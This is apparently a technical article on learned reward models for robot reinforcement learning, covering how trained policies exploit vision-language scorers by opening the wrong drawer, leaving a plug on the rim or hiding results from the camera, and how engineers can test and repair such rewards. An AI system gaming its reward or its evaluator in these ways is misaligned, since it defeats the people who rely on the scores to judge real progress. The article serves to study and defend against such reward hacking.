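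The researchers also compared perceived success with true success on each task, measuring them as the highest progress score and the highest true reward in each execution, averaged over executions. A policy with high perceived success but low true success is exploiting the model that scores it, and this was the main kind of failure with GPT-5 and Gemini. When SOLE-R1 failed, both numbers were usually low. Its scores correctly reflected that the robot had not finished, but they were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

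To find out what the models got wrong, the researchers reviewed 100 executions by hand and gave each failure a main cause:

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Object's condition unclear from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit because the scene resembled the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported a success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% |
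| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

These are shares of each model's failures, so SOLE-R1's higher figures in the first two rows do not mean it missed more events in total.

A cautious reward model can fail because a learning algorithm needs differences between rewards. Suppose the model gives a score of 5 whenever the gripper hides the plug. Hovering over the socket, lining up the plug and pushing it halfway in would then all earn 5, so the algorithm couldn't learn from the scores which action is better. Schroeder and colleagues saw robots hover near objects, tap handles repeatedly and grasp the same object again and again without making progress.

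A generous model that gives every hidden plug a score of 90 also fails to distinguish these actions. But it rewards hiding the plug more than leaving it in view, so the robot learns the wrong behavior instead of learning nothing. The cautious model's failure is easier to notice because the reward stays low. With the generous model, the reward rises during training as it would if the robot were learning the task.

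When the written explanations were removed from SOLE-R1's training, its scores became flatter and more tasks failed for lack of signal. Without the videos containing random actions, policies exploited the model more often, even though its training still included reversed videos. This supports the earlier argument that a reward model needs to see realistic failures. Even with the full model, success stayed below 50% on 16 of the tasks, and the researchers warn that policies can still exploit its errors.

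### Changing the instruction to reduce false positives

An easier remedy is to change only the instruction given to the reward model. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* begins with a simulated robot that has to pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg. Given the ordinary task description, a vision-language model often classified the attempt as a success while the robot was still lifting the nut. Policies trained on these classifications earned more computed reward but never completed the task.

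Their method, Demo2Reward, uses a second vision-language model to rewrite the instruction. This model sees a demonstration and some of the first model's mistakes, then proposes new wording. The program tests each proposal on clips from a few demonstrations, cutting each demonstration after every frame so that most clips show an unfinished task. It keeps the wording with the highest value of

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

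The small weight on the second term makes avoiding false positives the priority. In a can-moving task, the original instruction accepted 26.1% of unfinished clips and all finished ones, for a value of about 0.749. The best new instruction accepted no unfinished clips and 68.8% of finished ones, for a value of about 1.007.

An instruction that rejects everything would have a value of 1.000, which is almost as high, but a robot could learn nothing from it. The search sometimes gets stuck on such instructions, so the researchers ran it ten times for each task and kept the best result. The chosen instruction still rejected nearly a third of the successes, but policies learned better with it than with the original.

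The new instructions define success more specifically, for example by requiring the mug to be "fully under the coffee machine". One calls a blue stick red because the model tended to classify it as red. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, the policy trained with Demo2Reward did about as well as one trained with a hand-defined success test. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

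Even so, a false positive rate of zero on these clips is weak evidence that a policy can't exploit the reward. Every clip comes from a successful demonstration, so none shows a robot stopping partway through the task and moving away. RoboReward's shortened videos have the same gap.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (October 2026), a different group from the developers of HIL-SERL, described a kind of exploitation that can occur while the robot is getting better at its task. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open.

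The researchers used the drawer positions stored in the simulator to sort each execution into one of three outcomes:

- a success, if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open;
- a wrong-object failure, if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further;
- another failure, in all remaining cases.

The reward model received eight video frames from a separate camera and had no access to these positions. The reward was the model's estimate of the probability of success at the last frame.

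The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of executions and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run used 5,040 further executions, and the researchers then tested the resulting policy from 512 fixed starting conditions. As a control, they trained the same policy on the true reward, which was how far the middle drawer had actually opened. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over five runs for each of the first and last rows and three runs for each of the others.

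| Reward used for training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True drawer opening | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A team that measured only the success rate would conclude that training with Robometer had worked. The control used the same task, initial policy and training method, so the increase in wrong-object failures came from the learned reward. The difference between Robometer and the true reward was 9.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 13.

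Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real robot arm and cabinet without further training, with 120 trials for the initial policy and 120 for each reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the true reward. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true reward. The difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards is hard to attribute to chance, with a confidence interval of about 4 to 25 points, but the difference in success could easily be due to chance.

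### Why an accuracy test missed the problem

Before training, Robometer had seemed good overall at telling successes from failures, but not when the robot opened the wrong drawer. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so a perfect model gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 across all of the initial policy's executions, but only 0.539 when the failures were limited to wrong-drawer ones.

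The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 did not. Robometer's AUROC for the latter was 0.914, so

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Most failures were easy to recognize because the robot had made little progress, and they hid the model's near-random performance on the others.

A robot can earn a reward for acting on the wrong object even in full view of the camera, so better cameras alone would not solve this. The researchers rescored the same videos with different instructions. When they changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02, so the scores did depend on the type of task. But when they asked for the top drawer, executions that had opened the middle drawer scored 0.75 on average, while those that had opened the top drawer scored only 0.60. The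 model detected that a drawer had opened but did not match the instruction to the right one. Similarly, a robot facing a row of network sockets could earn a false reward by inserting the plug perfectly into the wrong socket.

### Why success and failure can rise together

A short calculation explains how training can increase both outcomes. Many training methods try to raise the average score without moving the policy too far from where it started. Let p be the initial probability of an outcome, p′ its probability after training, and s its score. The training problem is then to choose the probabilities p′ that maximize

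Σ p′s − β Σ p′ log(p′/p)

where each sum runs over all outcomes. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much a distribution has changed. The constant β sets the penalty for change, so a smaller β means stronger optimization.

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another therefore can't improve the total, which requires

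s − β log(p′/p) = the same constant for every outcome

Solving for p′ gives

p′(outcome) ∝ p(outcome) · exp(score/β)

Training multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that depends on its score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here is the calculation with rounded starting rates from the drawer task, made-up scores and β = 0.5:

| Outcome | Before | Score | exp(score/β) | Product | After |
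|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 33% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.69 | 27% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 40% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both almost double, replacing executions in which the robot had achieved little. For this to happen, the reward model only has to score opening the wrong drawer above most of what the robot was doing before, even if it scores opening the right drawer higher.

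Success and wrong-object failures get the same score, so their ratio stays at 17 to 14 however strong the optimization. With β = 0.1, success reaches about 55% and wrong-object failures about 45%. More training of this kind can't raise success much further, because almost no other failures remain.

If the wrong drawer scores higher than the right one, strong optimization eventually replaces successes with wrong-drawer failures too. This happened in a more restricted experiment, in which training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steered the policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. With the true reward, the same setup produced 54 successes.

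The formula only redistributes probability among behaviors the initial policy already produces, whereas real training can also produce new ones. Even so, its predictions were fairly close on the drawer task. Luo and colleagues applied it to the scores of the individual executions and chose β to match the increase in reward during training. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. It was less accurate for the true reward, predicting a small fall in wrong-object failures that did not occur.

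### Predicting the problem before training

When optimization is weak, the formula implies that an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average over all executions. In the made-up example, the wrong drawer scores 0.8, well above the overall average of about 0.39. Robometer's actual averages were 0.61 for the wrong drawer and 0.32 overall.

Engineers can therefore run a check before training. They run the initial policy, label each execution, score it with the reward model, and compare the average score for wrong-object failures with the average for the executions those failures could replace. The researchers used 120 to 512 executions for this, far fewer than a training run uses. On a real robot, a person can label the videos. When the researchers scored their videos of the real robot's initial policy, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and all executions averaged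 0.10, so the check would have given a warning there too.

Choosing which outcomes to compare requires some knowledge of the policy. In a second simulated task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so it sometimes stacked the decoy instead of the correct cube. The researchers therefore compared the scores for stacking each cube. In one arrangement, the decoy scored 0.67 and the correct cube scored 0.55, so they predicted that training would make the error more common. Training with Robometer raised the error rate from 20% to 69%. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions, so swapping the cubes reversed the prediction, and training then reduced the error rate from 18% to zero.

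The check gave the right answer in all nine of the researchers' main comparisons, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It can only detect errors that the initial policy already makes and that somebody has thought to label. If a policy opens the wrong drawer once in a thousand executions, a sample of 120 will probably not include that error, even though training could make it common.

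### Putting the other drawers back

The researchers also repaired the reward without retraining the model or labeling any executions. After each execution, their program takes the simulator states behind the eight video frames and resets every object not mentioned in the instruction to its starting position. It then renders the frames again and gives them to the same reward model. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new video shows the robot moving but the upper drawer staying closed.

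This reduced the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still scored 0.61. After training with the repaired reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as with the true reward. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained with the original scores. In the stacking arrangement where the error had become common, the repair eliminated it and raised success from 19% to 82%.

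Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help. Neither did a simpler rule that gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than 1 mm. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot had also nudged another drawer, so the rule withheld the reward from nearly every success. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

With this repair, the reward can no longer penalize a robot for disturbing other objects, so a robot that opened both drawers would get full credit. The repair also requires a simulator that can restore each moment of an execution, which rules it out for robots that learn entirely in the real world.

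A small success classifier may be more practical for such a robot. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labeled executions, including some from policies that had already learned from a flawed reward. When they used this classifier to train from a different initial policy, success rose by 15.8 points without an increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score did not help further. The labels came from the simulator, but on a real cabinet a person could supply them by noting which drawer had opened.

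## Testing a reward before and during training

Robometer was good at telling successes from failures overall, but training with it still made robots open the wrong drawer more often. To catch such an error in advance, an engineer has to test the reward on what the robot actually does, using labels that don't come from the reward. For the plug, the test could have five steps:

1. Define success physically. The plug is fully inserted, the latch is closed, and the plug stays in when a fixed program pulls the cable with a set force. The definition should also say which results must last. A plug that falls out again no longer counts, but a contact that the robot had to wipe first still counts as wiped.
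2. Run the policy that is about to be trained, and keep every execution.
3. Label each execution using better evidence than the reward receives. If the reward uses a camera, a technician can inspect the latch after the pull. A second person should label some of the executions independently, because labels contain mistakes too.
4. Compute the reward for each execution and count its errors separately for each kind of failure, such as a plug on the rim, a crooked plug, an open latch or the wrong socket. Average scores matter as well, since the wrong-drawer failures that became more common in training had scored above average beforehand.
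5. Repeat the test during training, because the policy will start to fail in new ways.

Published accuracy figures can't replace the second step, because accuracy varies widely between robots and tasks. RoboReward 8B's grades were off by 0.67 on average, but Lee and colleagues found an error of 1.39 on videos from one two-armed robot. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested how well Robometer detected failures on seven tasks. They used the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of failures it caught and the share of its alarms that were correct. The score ranged from 0.58 for folding a towel to 0.94 for moving a banana.

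A checker's accuracy also depends on the source of the videos. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behavior, describes a project that tested one checker on real recordings and on videos of the same tasks generated by a neural network. The checker was eight percentage points less accurate on the generated videos.

A reward model's accuracy on recorded executions partly predicts how well a policy trained with it will perform. On three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues trained policies with reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance. Poor accuracy is therefore a good reason to reject a reward, but the drawer experiments showed that good accuracy is not enough to justify accepting one.

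### What a 3% false positive rate means

Suppose a policy seats the plug in 5% of its executions. The reward accepts 95% of the successes (its sensitivity) and wrongly accepts 3% of the failures. It is right about 97% of all executions. But among the executions it rewards, the share that really succeeded is

(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95) ≈ 0.63

More than a third of the rewards go to failures, because there are 19 failures for every success. Low starting rates like this are common. The two real-robot policies that Lee and colleagues improved with RoboReward started at 5% and 10%. If the error rates stay the same, the rewards become more reliable as the policy improves:

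| True success rate | Rewarded executions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 5% | 63% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 97% |

A 3% average can also include a type of failure that always earns the reward. Suppose one failure in 33 leaves the plug straight on the rim, and the reward accepts all of these failures and no others. The policy can then earn the full reward by always leaving the plug there.

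### How many failures to check

If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false positives in 300 independent failures is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a reward is tested on 300 failed attempts and marks none of them as a success, its false positive rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For n failed attempts, this upper bound is approximately 3/n, so 30 attempts with no false positives show only that the rate is below about 10%.

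The calculation applies separately to each kind of failure. If only 10 of the 300 failures left the plug on the rim, the rate for those could still be as high as 26%. An engineer can collect more of these failures by steering the robot to leave the plug there, though staged failures may look different from those the policy produces.

For 95% of the rewards to be correct at a 5% success rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.26%. Confirming that would take roughly 1,140 failed attempts, all correctly labeled as failures, or nine and a half hours of inspection at 30 seconds each. At a 50% success rate, a false positive rate of 5% would be enough, and 59 correctly labeled failures would confirm it. This is a practical reason to start with demonstrations, so that the policy already succeeds fairly often when training with the learned reward begins.

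Frames from one execution don't count as separate failures. The engineer should choose the number of executions in advance, or use a statistical test designed for repeated looks at the data, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the reward seem safer than it is.

### A benchmark with separate labels for events and views

In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues released RRM-Bench-1K, a public test for reward models that follows much of this procedure. Its 1,117 videos show learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot, so the failures arose naturally. Up to three cameras recorded each attempt, so some videos show the same attempt from different angles. Others pair part of an attempt with a narrower instruction.

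For each task, the researchers listed the conditions that earn credit. Annotators then marked when the robot met a condition, failed at it or undid it in each execution. A program turned these marks into a score over time, which the researchers call the task state. The score falls when the robot undoes a condition it had met.

A separate label records whether each camera shows enough to judge the task. The evidence was sufficient in 715 videos, partial in 374 and insufficient in 28. If the robot puts an object in a drawer and the wrist camera does not show this, the task state still records a success, but that camera's view gets a lower evidence label.

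Four groups of videos, called contrast suites, separate success from things that usually accompany it:

| Suite | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | Whether a motion had its effect | Wiping a table with an empty gripper |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | Whether the object, place and order were right | Putting a product in the wrong basket |
| Persistence/Reversal | Whether a result lasted | Shelving books, then knocking over the shelf |
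| Visibility | Whether the camera shows the result | A wrist camera facing the front of a drawer |

The team tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen were versions of 14 specialized methods, including most of the general reward models described earlier. Seven were general-purpose vision-language models, and the last was a model that chooses among fixed answers.

### Good at ranking executions, poor at noticing setbacks

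The strongest evaluators were good at identifying the best executions by final score. In 28 tasks where some executions achieved more than others, GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, gave its highest score to the most complete execution 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. When the researchers kept only the tenth of executions that each evaluator scored highest, all of those selected using Robometer and 93% of those selected using RoboReward were complete successes, compared with 47% for a random selection. VLAC-8B did no better than random, at 40%.

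The researchers also counted how many of 34 failures from the first two suites scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder (a large specialized model), 9% for Robometer, and 72% for VLAC-8B. The 3% is one failure out of 34, which would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 13% even if the 34 were a random sample of failures.

Tracking an execution as it happened was much harder for the evaluators. The researchers took one reading per second and checked whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction as each change in the task state. Of the 17,381 changes, 1,702 were downward. No evaluator was as accurate as a program that always answers "rising", which is right 90.2% of the time.

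This table compares several evaluators with a program that ignores the video and reports only elapsed time. The ranking column gives Kendall's τ for final scores within each task.

| Evaluator | Correlation with time | Ranking | Falls detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.000 | 0 | 0% | none predicted |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
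| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.08 | 50% | 11% |

About 10% of all changes were falls, so random predictions of a fall would be right about 10% of the time. TOPReward's predictions of falls were hardly better. RoboReward missed nearly all falls, even though it was one of the best at selecting successes. Among specialized models with one camera, VLAC-Cut had the best balance of the two fall measures, but it gave half of the 34 failures scores like those of successes. Results also depended on how a model was queried. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw only two neighboring images at a time, it detected 36% of the falls, but only 33% of the falls it predicted were real.

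These figures make the evaluators look somewhat worse than they are, because about half of the falls mark the end of a failed attempt, where the labels had given the robot temporary credit for trying. An evaluator that never gave that credit had none to remove. But the evaluators also missed many physical setbacks. General-purpose models given the whole video detected between 12% and 39% of the 704 falls that followed a drop or a failed release. When the robot put an object in the wrong place, which looks like progress unless the evaluator checks it against the instruction, these models detected at most 6% of the falls, and no specialized model detected more than half.

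### Why a clock gets a perfect score

Researchers often test a progress model by measuring its value-order correlation (VOC), the correlation between its scores and elapsed time over successful demonstrations. A clock with no information about the robot gets a VOC of exactly 1.000, because its score at time t of a video of length T is t/T, which rises linearly with time.

The measure can't distinguish progress from elapsed time because the two rise together in a good demonstration and diverge only when something goes wrong. If a robot seats the plug after eight seconds and pulls it out again after nine, progress falls, but a score based only on elapsed time keeps rising. That score also reaches 1 at the end of every video, so it can't rank a success above a failure.

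Trained models can have the same weakness. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained an ordinary vision-language model on a dataset of robot failures and compared it with a Robometer not trained on it. The new model had a higher correlation with time (VOC), 0.73 against 0.65, but its ranking score was 0.10 against Robometer's 0.44. A developer who chose by VOC would therefore pick the new model, even though it could hardly tell good executions from bad ones.

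In RRM-Bench-1K, 131 executions included a setback or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores followed elapsed time more closely than the task state on most of these executions, though usually by a small margin. A developer who reports VOC should also report the result of scoring by elapsed time alone, and separately test whether scores fall when the robot loses progress.

### Why TOPReward did well in one test and badly in another

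TOPReward did poorly on RRM-Bench-1K. It picked the most complete execution only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance, and gave 56% of the 34 failures scores like those of successes. These results are surprising because Chen and colleagues reported that TOPReward detected success very well. On 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, its AUROC was 0.939 with the same 8-billion-parameter model that Liang, Lin and colleagues used, and 0.965 with a larger one, compared with 0.930 for Robometer.

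The two tests used different scores. For success detection, Chen and colleagues first computed

m_t = log P("True") − log P("False")

for the video up to time t, and measured how much m rose from the start of the video to the end. They then asked whether the full video showed a success, took the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", and added the two results after putting them on a common scale. Liang, Lin and colleagues used only TOPReward's basic score r_t, the log-probability of "True", rescaled within each video:

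(r_t − lowest r) / (highest r − lowest r)

This rescaling removes most of the information needed to compare executions. Suppose r climbs from −6 to −0.5 when the robot seats the plug, and from −6 to −4 when it stops at the rim. Both videos end with a rescaled score of 1. Chen and colleagues use the rescaled version only to show progress within a video.

Rescaling doesn't change correlations, however, so it can't explain why TOPReward's correlation with time was 0.94 on Chen and colleagues' own benchmark but 0.38 on RRM-Bench-1K and 0.40 when Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested it on new videos. One possible cause is the implementation, since RRM-Bench-1K ran TOPReward with the Robometer team's code. Chen and colleagues found that wrapping the prompt in a chat format cut the correlation from 0.945 to 0.500. The videos may also have been harder.

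The comparisons also differed. RRM-Bench-1K compares executions of the same task, while Chen and colleagues pooled executions across tasks. Only six tasks appear in both the successful and failed collections for that robot in their dataset. A score that happens to be higher on some tasks could therefore gain or lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to how well it separates success from failure.

Running Chen and colleagues' success score on the RRM-Bench-1K videos would show how much the formula matters. Until someone does, the high figure applies only to that score on the videos used to measure it, and it is little evidence about the progress curve. An engineer should test the exact formula, prompt and code that will compute the reward.

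### When the camera misses the result

To measure the effect of a poor view, Liang, Lin and colleagues took 347 videos that showed partial or insufficient evidence and compared them with better views of the same executions. The average of the F1 scores for rises and for falls was lower with the poor view for 24 of 26 evaluators, by up to 0.129. In one successful execution, a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed the drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which had not shown the opener going in.

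None of the evaluators indicated that the decisive view was missing. In 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, most of the general-purpose models still rated the robot as making progress when they compared neighboring images. This is partly because the prompt allowed only two answers, better or worse, and required a choice even if the evidence was unclear. When the same models scored the whole video, their scores stayed nearly constant, which is sensible if nothing is visible, but the test counted it as an error. The specialized models always return a score, so they cannot abstain.

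Extra cameras can supply the missing evidence. With three cameras, the average F1 rose by 0.07 to 0.10 for the four versions of Robo-Dopamine, consistent with its designers' own multi-view test, and by 0.05 for SOLE-R1. Part of Robo-Dopamine's gain may come from a disadvantage in the single-camera test, which filled all three of the model's inputs with the same image. A poor main view combined with the other two cameras gave better results than a good view alone. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into one picture, did not improve.

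GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 0.635 to 0.727 when it compared neighboring moments from three cameras. The gain was nearly as large when each camera alone showed enough, so the benefit did not come only from seeing past obstacles.

A reward program needs an equivalent of the human raters' "cannot tell" for executions where no camera shows the result. One option is to train a small classifier to detect whether the gap at the socket is visible, and to use the success score only when it is. In 1,000 executions from the policy that succeeds 5% of the time, the reward accepts about 48 successes and 28 failures. If the gap is hidden in 10 of those successes and 25 of those failures, the program sets these 35 aside. Of the remaining 41 accepted executions, 38 are real successes, which is 93% instead of 63%. A technician can inspect the 35 set aside in under 20 minutes.

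This assumes that the visibility classifier is accurate, so the engineer should measure how often it abstains on bad views and how often it abstains needlessly on good ones. The engineer should also monitor the abstention rate during training, in case the policy learns to block the view.

### Selecting data needs less accuracy than training

A reward that is too unreliable for reinforcement learning may still be useful for other jobs. Wan and colleagues distinguish four uses, which make different demands:

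| Use | Where the executions come from | What the score needs |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data | Recorded without access to the score | Good average accuracy, with false positives counted separately |
| Comparing policies | Recorded without access to the score | Good average accuracy and calibration |
| Training reward | A policy that changes to raise the score | No errors that the policy can find and repeat |
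| Stopping the robot during a task | A policy running live | The same, plus a fast answer |

With the same 1,000 executions, an engineer could keep the 76 that the reward accepts and train a new policy to imitate them. Successes would make up 63% of this data instead of 5%. The 28 failures would do some harm, but their number would not grow, because the robot made the recordings before anyone applied the reward. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy can repeat a rewarded failure thousands of times.

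False positives can harm the resulting policy even when a reward is used only to select training data. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used several methods to select clips from recordings of a two-armed robot, then trained policies on the selected clips. Some methods found plenty of clips of the right task but included more failed or clumsy attempts, and the policies trained on those selections did much worse.

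Very strict selection also starts to resemble training. Searching harder for a high score makes a program more likely to find an error in the reward, even though the reward hasn't changed. Suppose 3% of executions are failures that score higher than any success. If the program picks the highest-scoring of four executions, the chance that it picks such a failure is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. If it picks the highest-scoring of 100, the chance is about 95%.

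Liang, Lin and colleagues recommend introducing an evaluator gradually. It can first select recorded data, then choose among candidate actions or reject known mistakes on a running robot, and then guide small policy updates. They leave full training against its scores until last.

### Rechecking as the policy changes

During training, the easiest check is to inspect a random sample of the executions that earned the reward. If all of 60 are real successes, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rewards at that stage are false. The sample should also include some unrewarded executions, because a reward that starts rejecting real successes also gives the policy a wrong training signal. Wan and colleagues recommend labeling executions from the first and last versions of the policy in the same way, which shows how much the reward's error rate has grown.

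They also propose scoring both versions with a panel of other evaluators that played no part in training, and calculating

(improvement according to the panel) / (improvement according to the training reward)

If the training reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the panel's average rises from 0.2 to 0.35, the ratio is 0.15/0.6, or 0.25, meaning only a quarter of the improvement shows up in the panel. The ratio means little if every measure in the panel has the same blocked view as the reward, so for the plug, at least one measure should involve pulling on the cable.

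Error margins measured before training can also become invalid. In conformal prediction, a common way of setting them, an engineer measures how wrong the score was on a set of labeled executions and uses, for example, the 95th percentile of those errors as the margin for later scores. About 95% of later errors will fall within the margin if the later executions come from the same source as the labeled ones. This condition no longer holds once training on the score changes the policy's behavior, so the engineer has to measure the margin again on new executions.

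An engineer can also look for false positives before the policy encounters them. According to Wan and colleagues, as of September 2026 nobody in robotics had run an automated search for false positives in a learned evaluator. A person can do a simple version by hand in an afternoon by steering the robot to rest the plug on the rim, block the camera, use the wrong socket, or let go halfway, and checking whether any of these earns a reward.
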